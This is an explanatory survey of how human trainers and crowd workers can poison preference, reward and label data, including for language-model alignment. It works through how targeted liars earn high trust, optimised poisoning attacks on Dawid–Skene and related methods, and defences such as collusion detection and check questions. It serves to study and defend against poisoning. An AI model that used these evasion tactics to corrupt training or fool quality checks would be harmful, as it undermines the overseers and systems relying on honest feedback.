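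So a saboteur who lies about everything would probably help this learner, as long as honest trainers outnumber the saboteurs. A trainer who has mixed up the buttons would also get negative trust. If that trainer noticed the mistake and started answering correctly, the learner would reverse the correct labels until it had received enough of them to change the trust value. A saboteur could cause the same problem on purpose by switching to true answers.

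Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tried the same formula on real judgements. In their larger data set, 4,091 crowd workers had picked the older person in pairs of faces. Estimating how far to trust each worker put 79.21 per cent of pairs in the right order, barely more than the 79.01 per cent from a plain Bradley–Terry model. One likely reason is that the creators of the data set had already removed workers who failed check questions.

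The advantage appeared when Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who guessed, always chose the same side, or reversed their answers. Plain Bradley–Terry got much worse as the share of these workers grew to 44.4 per cent, while the methods with signed trust held up best. But the original workers were still a majority, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they aren't.

Similar methods are now used for language models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and reverses the direction of training for labels that are probably wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers reliability from disagreements between annotators and scales the training updates accordingly.

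### Trainers who lie some of the time

Hosseini and colleagues also tried weaker adversaries alongside three reliable trainers. Some favoured the worse stretch only slightly, and trust in them was slightly negative. Others reversed a random share of their answers and gave the rest honestly. When they reversed half, trust in them settled at about zero. When they reversed a quarter, it dipped below zero early on and then settled slightly above. The learned reward was right in every run.

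The learner therefore gives these part-time liars less weight but doesn't reverse their labels, which is the right response when the lies are random. If a quarter of a trainer's labels are false and the learner can't tell which, reversing them all would spoil three true labels for every false one it repaired. The false labels still enter the reward model as if they were true, but they are spread thinly over all kinds of behaviour, where other labels can correct them.

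### A liar who chooses where

None of these experiments includes a trainer who picks where to lie, so we can only infer from the likelihood how much trust such a trainer would get. Suppose the reward model is already correct, every pair has a gap of 2 points as in the grid example, and we leave out the rescaling. Trust then settles where σ(2α) equals the share of the trainer's labels that favour the better stretch:

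| Trainer | Labels favouring the better stretch | Inferred trust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with the usual errors | 88% | 1.00 |
| Reverses a random quarter of answers | 69% | 0.40 |
| Guesses | 50% | 0 |
| Reverses everything | 12% | −1.00 |
| Lies on a chosen tenth of pairs, usual errors elsewhere | 79% | 0.67 |
| Lies on a chosen tenth of pairs, no errors elsewhere | 90% | 1.10 |

The last trainer gets more trust than an honest one, because honest trainers sometimes pick the detour by accident and a liar who is careful everywhere else makes fewer false statements overall. The trust estimate would therefore not detect this targeted corruption, and would even give the liar extra influence.

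A trainer who chooses which pairs to lie about could mislabel more than a tenth of them and still be trusted. The slope for trust multiplies each label by its gap, so lies about close calls have little effect. At a trust of 1, a lie about a gap of 2 contributes 1.76 to the slope, but a lie about a gap of 0.2 contributes only 0.11. If the reward model is correct, trust stays positive as long as the gaps on the truthfully labelled pairs add up to more than the gaps on the falsely labelled ones, so a trainer could even lie about most pairs and keep a positive trust if the lies were about close calls.

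The reward model may also be wrong exactly where the trainer lies. The learner measures gaps with the reward it has learned so far. If only the liar has labelled routes through the doorway, the model's estimates of what those routes are worth depend mostly on the liar's labels. The model may then score the detour above the direct route, in which case the lies count as agreement and raise the learner's trust in the liar.

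The remaining protection is other people's labels for the same or similar behaviour. If four trainers label doorway routes equally often and one of them lies about those routes, about 66 per cent of the labels still favour the direct route. If four trainers out of ten lie about them, the share falls to 53 per cent, and the extra trust that careful liars earn could be enough to outweigh the honest labels. Four out of ten who reversed *everything* would do little harm, because the learner would flip their labels. Protection against targeted lies therefore requires an honest majority in every part of the task that matters, and an attacker who can choose which pairs to label can look for a part without one.

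Hosseini and colleagues leave two improvements to future work. The first is to let trust vary with the situation, so that the learner could distrust someone only at the doorway. It would then have to estimate many more values from the same labels, and it would still need honest labels about the doorway for comparison. The second is to use an external anchor to determine whether the learned reward has the correct sign. Even a few pairs with known answers could do that, because the reward and its negative predict opposite answers to every question. To detect the targeted liar, some of those pairs would have to be about the doorway.

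## Crowd workers who earn trust and then spend it

The arithmetic for TriTrust-PBRL suggests that a trainer who lies only in a few chosen places could earn more trust than an honest one. Researchers have measured this effect in crowd labelling, where companies pay people online to label items such as photographs or tweets. Several workers label each item and nobody has the right answers, so a program must estimate both the answers and each worker's accuracy. Some interactive learners estimate their trainers' consistency in the same way, so similar attacks could work on them.

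### Rating workers without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records from the recorded answers alone, without knowing the patients' true responses. Its model is now a standard one in crowd labelling.

For items whose label is either 0 or 1, the model gives each worker k two figures. The first, α_k, is the probability that the worker answers 1 when the truth is 1. The second, β_k, is the probability that the worker answers 0 when the truth is 0. The program starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as a majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. It re-estimates the workers with

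α_k = Σ ω_m x_km / Σ ω_m

where x_km is the worker's label for item m, ω_m is the current probability that the true label is 1, and the sums cover the items this worker labelled. In other words, α_k is the share of the probable 1s that the worker labelled 1. A matching formula gives β_k. The program then re-estimates the answers with

ω_m = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

Here p is the estimated share of items whose true label is 1. A is the probability that item m would receive the labels it did if its true label were 1. The program computes A by multiplying together α_k for each worker who answered 1 and 1 − α_k for each worker who answered 0. B is the same probability if the true label were 0. The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

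Workers who usually agree with the probable answers gain influence. A worker who contradicts the others on every item loses influence, and if both of that worker's figures fall below 0.5, each of their labels counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

### How one worker can outvote three

If α and β are equal for each worker and both labels are equally common, a label's weight is the log-odds of the worker's accuracy a, which is ln(a / (1 − a)). Three honest workers with an accuracy of 0.7 have a weight of 0.85 each, or 2.54 together. One worker rated 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote all three.

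An attacker can get such a rating without being that accurate. Suppose the attacker labels 100 items and lies about ten of them. The three honest workers are right about all 100, but their ratings stay at 0.7 because of mistakes elsewhere. The majority vote rejects all ten lies, so the attacker's first rating is 0.90. These are the figures from then on:

| Round | Attacker's rating | Attacker's weight | Probability that each lie is true |
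|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.89 | 59% |
| Settled | 0.97 | 3.42 | 71% |

In the first round, the program gives each of the attacker's lies a 41 per cent chance of being true. That is too low for the program to accept the lie, but it earns the attacker partial credit. The credit raises the attacker's rating enough that, from the second round on, the program treats the lies as probably correct, and they improve the attacker's record.

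### Attack under disguise

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker controls a few workers and chooses their labels to

maximise Σ 1[after_m ≠ before_m] + λ Σ (α_j + β_j)

The first sum counts the items whose inferred answer changes when the attacker's workers join. The second adds up the ratings of those workers, and λ sets how much the ratings matter. Both sums depend on Dawid–Skene's output on everyone's labels, so the problem has one optimisation inside another.

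To solve it, Miao and colleagues let each false label be any number between 0 and 1 and replaced the count of changed answers with a smooth curve. They could then alternate between running Dawid–Skene and adjusting the labels slightly in the attacker's favor. On an item where the honest workers clearly agree, a small adjustment barely affects the first sum, so the second sum determines the label and the attacker tells the truth. Where the honest workers are divided, the first sum usually matters more and the attacker lies.

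The honest labels came from real people, of whom 64 had judged whether 2,134 smiles were genuine, 176 had matched 8,315 pairs of product listings, and 85 had judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets. Miao and colleagues added simulated attackers, who made up 3 to 27 per cent of the workers. Each attacker labelled as many items as the average honest worker, chosen at random.

When attackers made up 27 per cent of the workers, nearly half of the answers about smiles changed. Attackers who guessed, or who contradicted the honest answer every time, had little effect. Even two disguised attackers with 250 labels each changed over 213 answers, more than a tenth of the total. Some of those answers may have been for items that neither attacker labelled, because successful lies also lower the ratings of the honest workers who disagreed.

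The tweets were much harder to attack. Even with 27 per cent attackers, only about 2 per cent of the answers changed. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each smile. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since the product pairs had only three each and fewer of their answers changed than for the smiles. People probably also disagree more about smiles.

Miao and colleagues found that when 5 per cent of the workers were attackers, Dawid–Skene gave the disguised attackers higher ratings (α and β) than the honest workers. Attackers who always contradicted the others got very low ratings, and those who guessed got about 0.5. Dropping the lowest-rated workers would therefore not remove the disguised attackers.

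The share of changed answers probably overstates the damage to the smile data. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that some answers were wrong before the attack, so changing them can correct them.

### Attackers who choose their questions

Miao's attackers know which method the program uses, and they label whatever items they receive. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. It shows that Dawid–Skene, majority voting and several other methods are all forms of weighted voting, so an attacker can plan against one method and use the plan on another. Its attack, SubPac, also picks which items to label within a fixed budget of labels, and tends to pick those on which honest workers disagree.

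In their main test of attacks on methods unknown to the attackers, Chen and colleagues added five attackers to each of four real data sets, so that attackers made up 3 to 6 per cent of the workers. They planned the attacks against Dawid–Skene or a simplified version of it, then tried them on eight methods. On average, the attacks overturned 11 per cent of the correct answers on the least affected data set and 55 per cent on the most affected.

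These attackers were few, but each labelled half of the items. In the worst-hit data set, the product pairs, they supplied about 45 per cent of all labels. Limiting how many items one worker may label would probably have greatly weakened the attack.

Plans made against majority voting usually transferred less reliably, but in a few cases they turned more than 98 per cent of another method's correct answers into wrong ones. The sign ambiguity may explain this, because the method could have classified the honest workers as the ones giving reversed answers.

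Chen and colleagues then scored two attackers per data set on ten randomly chosen items with known answers:

| Task | Attackers | Honest workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering events in time | 75% | 84% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 74% | 84% |
| Judging sentiment | 87% | 80% |
| Matching products | 91% | 79% |

They describe their attackers as more reliable than normal workers on average, but that holds for only two of the four tasks. Attackers who followed Miao's plan scored much lower than honest workers in the same test. Miao and colleagues had found high ratings because they used Dawid–Skene's own estimates instead of an answer key, and successful lies inflate those estimates.

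The attackers also need to see a large share of the honest workers' labels. When they could see them for only 30 per cent of the items, they overturned less than 2 per cent of the correct answers on every data set.

### False ratings on a scale

A yes-or-no lie that loses the vote leaves the answer as it was, whereas a false number can shift an average a little every time. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods for ratings on a continuous scale. One of them, CRH, takes a weighted average of the ratings and then gives each worker the weight

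w = ln(D / d)

where d is the sum of the worker's squared distances from the current averages, and D is the total of d over all workers. Like Dawid–Skene, it repeats the two steps until they settle.

The attackers keep every rating within the range of the honest ones, so no single rating looks strange. They also rate much as honest workers do on some targets they have little chance of moving, which gives their ratings more weight on the other targets.

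In one data set, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100. When attackers made up 10 per cent of the workers, the average error on the targeted texts, measured as a squared distance, reached 93.69, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points. That was a large effect for four attackers, only one of whom rated any given target. In a separate comparison with 20 per cent attackers, the attackers had higher weights than the honest workers.

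Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of each item by size, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of those averages. The designer can use it without knowing whether an attack is under way. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It did better, but the designer has to know that there is an attack and how many attackers there are. It could also remove honest workers with unusual opinions.

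Neither defence is reliable when there are many attackers. With 30 per cent attackers, the median method still had a squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, or a typical shift of nearly 4 degrees.

### Telling the truth everywhere except on the target

Tahmasebian and colleagues also tested an attack that takes no planning. The attackers lie about the targeted items and tell the truth about all the others, so they only need to know the right answers to their own questions.

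The researchers compared eight methods on the product and tweet data. When attackers lied about everything, Dawid–Skene was among the most resistant. When they lied only about a chosen fifth of the product pairs or a chosen tenth of the tweets, it was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on those items. Its overall accuracy still tended to rise as more of these attackers joined, because they answered everything else correctly. A designer who watched only overall accuracy would therefore think the new workers were helping.

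This simple approach did more damage to the targets than a version of Miao's optimised attack when there were few attackers. It worked less well against Dawid–Skene when the list of targets was long, because lies then made up more of each attacker's record. More labels per item also helped Dawid–Skene resist the attack.

In another experiment, the attackers answered truthfully on a random share of items. A small share of true answers made them more harmful to the methods that rate workers, but with a larger share, the benefit of those answers outweighed the harm from the false ones.

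The attacks differ a good deal in what they require:

| Attack | What the attackers know | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | The method and all honest labels; a weaker version uses the honest labels for 30 per cent of items or more | None |
| Chen and colleagues | All honest labels, but not the method; a weaker version uses the labels for 30 per cent of items | None, though they scored attackers on known answers |
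| Fang and colleagues | The method and all honest ratings; a weaker version uses some of the ratings on the targets | Medians of group averages; removing influential workers |
| Tahmasebian and colleagues, simple targeted attack | The right answers to their own items | Comparison of eight existing methods |

Recent robustness tests can mislead if the simulated adversaries lie all the time. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), the experimenters created adversaries by replacing all of an annotator's labels with random or flipped ones. All the methods coped with a small number of these annotators. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that Dawid–Skene had the lowest error with up to 40 per cent adversarial annotators, while majority voting got much worse. Tahmasebian's comparison shows that a method that does well against blanket lying won't necessarily do well against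 targeted lying.

### Keeping earned trust from carrying over

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses attackers who behave well first and lie later. Auditors pool batches of results about whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Each batch gets a permanent weight of (1 + S)⁻², where S is a score based on the source's own record. A score of 0 gives full weight, and a score of 1 gives a quarter. Trust from earlier batches does not carry over, so a source cannot accumulate it. But a disguised worker mixes true and false answers in the same batch, so this rule can reduce the influence of the lies only if they affect that batch's score.

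*TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, assumes that attackers vote wrongly with a fixed probability. Against attackers who time their lies, it relies on three measures:

- *Reputation* falls when an auditor behaves inconsistently. This is the weakest protection if reputation depends on agreement with the outcome, since a successful lie then counts as agreement.
- *Hidden votes* stay secret until everyone has committed to an answer. This should help, because the optimised attacks depend on seeing the honest labels.
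- *Random assignment* stops auditors from choosing their cases. It would block the item selection in SubPac, but Miao's attack succeeded with randomly assigned items.

### When the learner decides what to ask

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the Advise algorithm to several trainers. The extended algorithm alternates between estimating the best action in each state and estimating each trainer's consistency, much as Dawid–Skene alternates between estimating the items' true labels and the workers' error rates. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) combines preference labels from people of unknown reliability, assuming that at least 51 per cent of them agree on what the agent should do.

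In the small grid world, the trainer who lies only about the square beside the doorway has the same record as the attacker who lies ten times in 100. That trainer could outvote three others rated 0.7 when they judge that square.

Interactive learning differs from crowd labelling in ways that could help either the adversary or the learner. A labelling project usually has a fixed list of items, whereas an agent misled by deliberately false feedback may never reach the states that would expose it.

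Erskine's agent asks only about the moves it is most unsure of. A lie succeeds most easily on those moves, so the agent's questions help an attacker find where to lie. But the trainer also gets fewer easy questions on which to build a good record. The agent starts with its own estimates of the actions' values, learned from the environment's reward, which give it a reference point that ordinary crowd labelling lacks.

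Language models trained on preference labels usually lack it too, and the questions put to annotators often have no single right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two data sets of human judgements about whether content was safe. Because Dawid–Skene treats all disagreement as error, its confidence exceeded 99 per cent for 92 per cent of the items in one set and 98 per cent in the other. High confidence therefore does not show that the labels are free of honest disagreement or attack.

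*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* , which scales training updates by how far reliable annotators agree, uses Dawid–Skene to choose the preferred answer in each comparison. Suppose three honest annotators rated 0.7 face one disguised annotator rated 0.95, and nobody declares a tie. Dawid–Skene picks the disguised annotator's answer. The agreement score s is then only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should be a warning. But the training weight is

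½ (1 + tanh(s / τ))

where τ is a positive setting chosen by the designer. This never falls below one half, so the false label would still count at least half as much as a unanimous one.

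## Finding adversaries by how they disagree, and by trusted checks

Disguised attackers can keep their accuracy ratings high, so a designer needs another way to detect them. One option is to look for trainers who make the same errors, as accomplices who have agreed on a lie would. Another is to compare trainers' answers with a few that the designer has checked personally.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

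Suppose five trainers each judge one proposed move on each of the small grid world's ten squares. A, B and C make honest mistakes, while D and E have agreed to lie about squares 9 and 10. In the table, ✓ marks a correct verdict and ✗ a wrong one.

| Trainer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
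| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

C and D are both right about eight of the ten squares, so each has a consistency of 0.8. But D agrees with E on all ten, while C agrees with each of the others on only six.

Ten squares are too few to prove much. If five trainers each made two mistakes at random, some pair would make the same two mistakes about one time in five. Over 1,000 squares with 200 errors each, two independent trainers would share about 40 errors, and a pair who shared all 200 would need an explanation other than chance. That explanation might not be sabotage. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) defines colluding workers as those who share information to gain an advantage, which would include people who copy answers to get paid sooner.

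### Sharing out the blame for disagreements

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for workers with unusual answers, without using any known correct answers. They consider only disputed items, those that received both possible labels. In the *soft* version of their algorithm, the workers on each side of a dispute share one unit of penalty equally. If one worker disagrees with four others, that worker gets a penalty of 1 and the four get 1/4 each. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they labelled, and the workers with the highest scores are the suspects.

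In the table above, this picks out the wrong people. The honest trainers, A, B and C, score 0.46, while the accomplices, D and E, score only 0.31, because an honest trainer bears the whole penalty for a mistake and the accomplices split the penalty for each lie.

The *hard* version gives the whole unit to one worker on each side, chosen to keep the workers' totals as even as possible, and it adds the penalties up instead of averaging them. This doesn't help with the table either, because four trainers get 3 and one gets 4, and any of them could be the one with 4.

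The hard rule is useful when a few adversaries label far more items than everyone else. Suppose 1,000 honest workers who make no mistakes label three items each, and each of 1,000 items gets three of their labels. Four adversaries then label every item wrongly. They win every vote by four to three, and the soft rule gives them a lower penalty than the honest workers (1/4 against 1/3). Under the hard rule, the four adversaries split 1,000 units of penalty for the wrong answers and get 250 each, while the honest workers get 1 each.

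### What the penalties can guarantee

The soft version has guarantees for simple behaviour. If there are no adversaries and workers are right more than half the time on average, a worker's expected penalty falls as their accuracy rises. Jagabathula and colleagues also analyse adversaries who answer "yes" to everything. Honest workers can expect lower penalties than these adversaries only if their share of the crowd, multiplied by their average accuracy, is more than one half. If their average accuracy is 80 per cent, more than 62.5 per cent of the workers must be honest. The requirement gets stricter as "yes" becomes the right answer more often, because the adversaries are then right more often.

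Cleverer adversaries can always do some damage. Suppose k of them pick k honest workers, label the same items and give the opposite answers. On items that no other honest worker labelled, the labels alone don't show which group is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that ignores workers' identities will get at least half of those items wrong. An agent with one honest trainer and one such adversary is in the same position.

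They also prove an upper limit on how many answers adversaries can spoil. Their labelling rule compares the two workers who took the penalties for an item and accepts the answer of the one with the lower penalty total. In the example with 1,000 items, four adversaries could spoil at most eight answers, whatever their strategy, compared with all 1,000 under majority voting. The limit is higher when some honest workers make mistakes, and the proof assumes that every item has at least one correct honest label. The adversaries may still be able to choose which answers they spoil.

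The experiments on real data had no planted adversaries. Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten workers with the highest penalties from each of five data sets and measured how accurately the remaining labels gave the true answers. These are the results for majority voting:

| Task | Nobody removed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
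| Order of events | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Relevance of documents, first set | 74.3% | 75.4% | 80.5% |
| Relevance of documents, second set | 64.2% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.6% | 69.8% | 73.3% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the number of removals that worked best, which a designer without the true answers would have to guess. Across all the numbers of removals tested, the hard version matched or improved accuracy in 70 per cent of cases.

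In a simulation with 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, Jagabathula and colleagues removed the ten with the highest penalties. Between 70 and 94 per cent of those removed were either adversaries or honest workers with an accuracy below 85 per cent. That is a good result for cleaning data, but the method doesn't separate bad intentions from poor work and wasn't meant to. They define an adversary as anyone whose answers don't fit their model of honest workers. The people they removed from the tweet data included four who were accurate on only one kind of tweet, perhaps because they had a different idea of what counts as positive.

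Removing highly inconsistent annotators can change what a system learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered them out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

An interactive agent could use the penalties if several trainers judged the same moves. A lone trainer never gets a penalty because there is nobody to disagree with, and two trainers always get equal penalties. Honest trainers who share a misconception split the penalties among themselves, just as colluding adversaries do. The algorithm might still flag a small group of these mistaken trainers, but if they outnumber the trainers who judge correctly, it is more likely to flag the correct ones.

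### Pairs who agree too often

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the clue that sets D and E apart. They start from the Dawid–Skene assumption that honest workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If two trainers have accuracies a and b, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of question, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

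which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. One number for each trainer therefore has to explain the agreement rates of all the pairs.

Collusion makes this impossible. Suppose the five trainers go on to judge thousands of moves. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and D and E still make all their errors together, so they always agree. Every other pair agrees 68 per cent of the time. Under the formula, D and E can always agree only if both are always right or both are always wrong. If they are always right, A, B and C must each be right 68 per cent of the time, because that is how often they agree with D. But then A and B should agree with each other only 56 per cent of the time, not 68. Assuming that D and E are always wrong leads to the same contradiction.

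In the general model, a table of agreement rates among honest workers has *low rank*, apart from its diagonal. This means that every entry off the diagonal can be computed from a few numbers for each worker, at most K² if there are K possible answers. If adversaries haven't seen the honest answers, their agreement with honest workers also fits this pattern, but their agreement with one another may not.

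The algorithm first estimates the low-rank part of the table. It then splits the workers into two groups according to whether their rows can be built from one another. The table does not identify the honest group, so the designer has to assume it is the larger one or name one trusted worker. The algorithm then condenses the suspected workers' labels into a single vote and combines it with the other workers' labels. This keeps any useful information the suspected workers gave but removes the advantage of their numbers. The theory requires more than K² honest workers, which means at least five for yes-or-no questions.

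Traganitis and Giannakis tested this on 60 simulated workers and 5,000 items. When 30 per cent of the workers were adversaries who told the truth on all the items they didn't target, the algorithm identified them almost perfectly. It was worse at detecting adversaries who also imitated honest mistakes. When these adversaries lied about only a small share of the items, the algorithm put all the workers in one group and detected no adversaries.

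Adversaries who lie together on only a few moves are hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two accomplices are right 80 per cent of the time on most moves but always lie together on a chosen 1 per cent. Their overall accuracy is 79.2 per cent, so they would agree 67.1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, compared with the 68.3 per cent they actually agree. Even if their accuracy were known, the learner would need about 5,500 questions that both had answered before the difference reached twice its standard error. If they lied together on half of the moves, about ten questions would be enough.

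Honest trainers can produce the same extra agreement. If 1 per cent of the moves fooled everyone, every honest pair would agree as often as the accomplices do. A group that shared a faulty display or bad instructions would stand out more, and the algorithm could not tell them from conspirators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the less obvious possibility that working conditions change people's state while they label, and so bias their labels in correlated ways.

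*Crowd-PrefRL* applies a related method to an interactive agent with simulated trainers. It weights each trainer using the main pattern in how all the trainers' preference labels vary together. In one test, 11 trainers wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups fairly clearly. After 100,000 steps they no longer did, because the robot had learned to do both and the groups now preferred the same clips. An agent can therefore detect a trainer with a different goal only while the trainers disagree about its behaviour. The four trainers who wanted high jumps were honest, although the theory behind the method calls such a group a "cartel".

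Both methods compare pairs of trainers, so they need several trainers who have answered the same questions. *Crowd-PrefRL* needs every trainer to answer every question.

### A few ratings of one's own

When most trainers are dishonest, a designer can't identify the honest ones by looking for agreement. Suppose three trainers rate routes through the grid truthfully, while six others rate them as if the doorway were in the fourth row instead of the third. The trainers within each group agree with each other, and the dishonest group is larger. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that the designer can resolve this by personally rating a limited number of items.

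Let α be the share of raters who are reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a group of at least that size. There can be at most 1/α separate groups this large, or ten if α is 0.1. The designer rates some randomly chosen items and picks the group that best matches those ratings.

In a large project, most pairs of raters have rated no items in common, so the algorithm can't sort them by comparing them directly. Instead, it estimates every rater's favourite items at once in a table with one row per rater, and limits how complicated the table can be. Reliable raters' rows are nearly identical, so they fit within the limit easily.

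Suppose there are as many raters as items, each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the best share β of them. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the true best, if the numbers of ratings are at least

each rater: constant × 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

the designer: constant × log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the project, and the theorem holds even if the adversaries collude and know how the reliable raters behave. But the numbers can be very large. Suppose 10 per cent of the raters are reliable, and the designer wants the best half of the items with an ε of 0.1. If both constants were 1, the designer would rate about 1,060 items and each rater would rate 20 million. Steinhardt and colleagues think each rater could probably rate fewer. As it stands, the theorem is better evidence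 that trusted ratings can make up for a dishonest majority than that the method is practical.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) reduces the work each rater has to do. If every rater judges ten random items and the honest ones make no mistakes, only slightly more than one rater in 1,024 needs to be honest. The designer again checks a fixed number of items, but the number of raters required for n items grows roughly as n¹⁰.

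Both results allow a few wrong answers, which matters if someone targets a few items to lie about. With an ε of 0.01, Steinhardt's algorithm could include ten worthless items among the 1,000 it selects and still meet its guarantee. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the designer can tell from the ratings that at most a handful of items are false, but not which ones. To find them reliably, the designer would have to check a fixed fraction of the whole collection.

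For an interactive agent, the items could be stretches of behaviour, and the agent could learn from the ones the algorithm selects. With only one trainer, there is one set of ratings to accept or reject, so the designer's own ratings serve as an ordinary accuracy test, which a careful liar can pass. Honest people who share a misconception would form their own group, and the designer's ratings would rule it out along with any saboteurs, unless the designer had the same misconception.

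### Checks that land where the lies are

The more common anchor is the check question, which designers mix in with ordinary questions. Checks work with a single trainer and don't depend on an honest majority. But a trainer who recognises them can answer them truthfully and lie about everything else, so designers have to keep the checks secret.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend checks that look like ordinary questions and have nearly certain answers. In an experiment with paid annotators, these checks gave a better picture of how people were working than questions that tell them which answer to give. Liu and colleagues wanted to detect low effort, and easy questions suit that purpose. An attacker's lies succeed most easily on questions that honest people disagree about, and these checks rarely cover such questions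 because few of them have nearly certain answers.

Random placement prevents the trainer from predicting where the checks will be, but a check reveals a targeted lie only if it falls on the target. If a trainer lies about 1 per cent of cases, n random checks all miss them with probability 0.99ⁿ. To hit at least one with 95 per cent probability, the designer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 checks, and that is for each trainer. A target of 10 per cent takes only 29 checks, but one of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

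A single failed check isn't enough to identify the liar either. An honest trainer who is right 90 per cent of the time fails about 30 of the 299 checks, while a liar who is accurate except where they lie fails about three. A designer who looks only at the score would therefore trust the liar more. The designer has to look at where the failures occur, and may need several in the same place.

A designer who knows which cases matter can aim the checks at them and use far fewer. Suppose a trainer fails three different checks about the step into the doorway. A trainer who was right 90 per cent of the time and made independent errors would do that only once in 1,000 times. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an honest trainer whose display showed the doorway as a wall would fail the same three checks.

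In interactive learning, a lie can affect how often checks hit it. If the false advice beside the doorway keeps the agent moving between two squares, and the designer draws checks from the squares the agent visits, about half of the checks will be about the lie, and at least one of five checks will hit it 97 per cent of the time. If a lie instead sends the agent down a worse route once per episode and has no effect on the next 99 steps, it is again only 1 per cent of cases.

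## Attacks on agents that learn online from rewards or preferences

Check questions and honest majorities give a learner some evidence outside the trainer's control. Some agents have neither and can learn only from one person's scores or preferences. If that person is an attacker who gives feedback while the agent is learning, they can also watch how the agent reacts and adjust their next lie.

### When the reward itself may be false

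If the trainer in the small grid world also handed out the points, REPaIR could no longer check the trainer's feedback against the agent's returns, because the trainer would control both. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study what an agent can learn in this position in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy.

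They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every learning method is at least half that of the worst method. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If the true reward of a state is R in one world, it is 1 − R in the other, and the corruption differs in a way that makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards G and G⁻ in the two worlds satisfy

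G + G⁻ = t

so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. Preference labels have the same problem in the form of the sign ambiguity, and more data doesn't solve it in either case.

Limiting the number of corrupted states isn't enough to protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues describe worlds in which at most two states give false rewards, most states are reasonably good, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. The agent may stay permanently in the state with the lowest true reward if that state appears to be the best. Even an agent that knows some rewards may be false and tries to maximise the true reward it expects can do this. With ten states at risk of corruption, it could lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 point per step.

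The agent can recover if it learns about each state from several places, for example when a supervisor describes one state while the agent is in another. If at most q states distort these reports, a majority vote over reports from more than 2q states is correct. One report from a state known to be safe is also enough. This approach suits a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but a trainer who wants to lie about the doorway can do so wherever the agent is. To protect against such trainers by the same argument, the designer would again need an honest majority, with more than 2q trainers of whom at most q lie.

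### How large the lies must be

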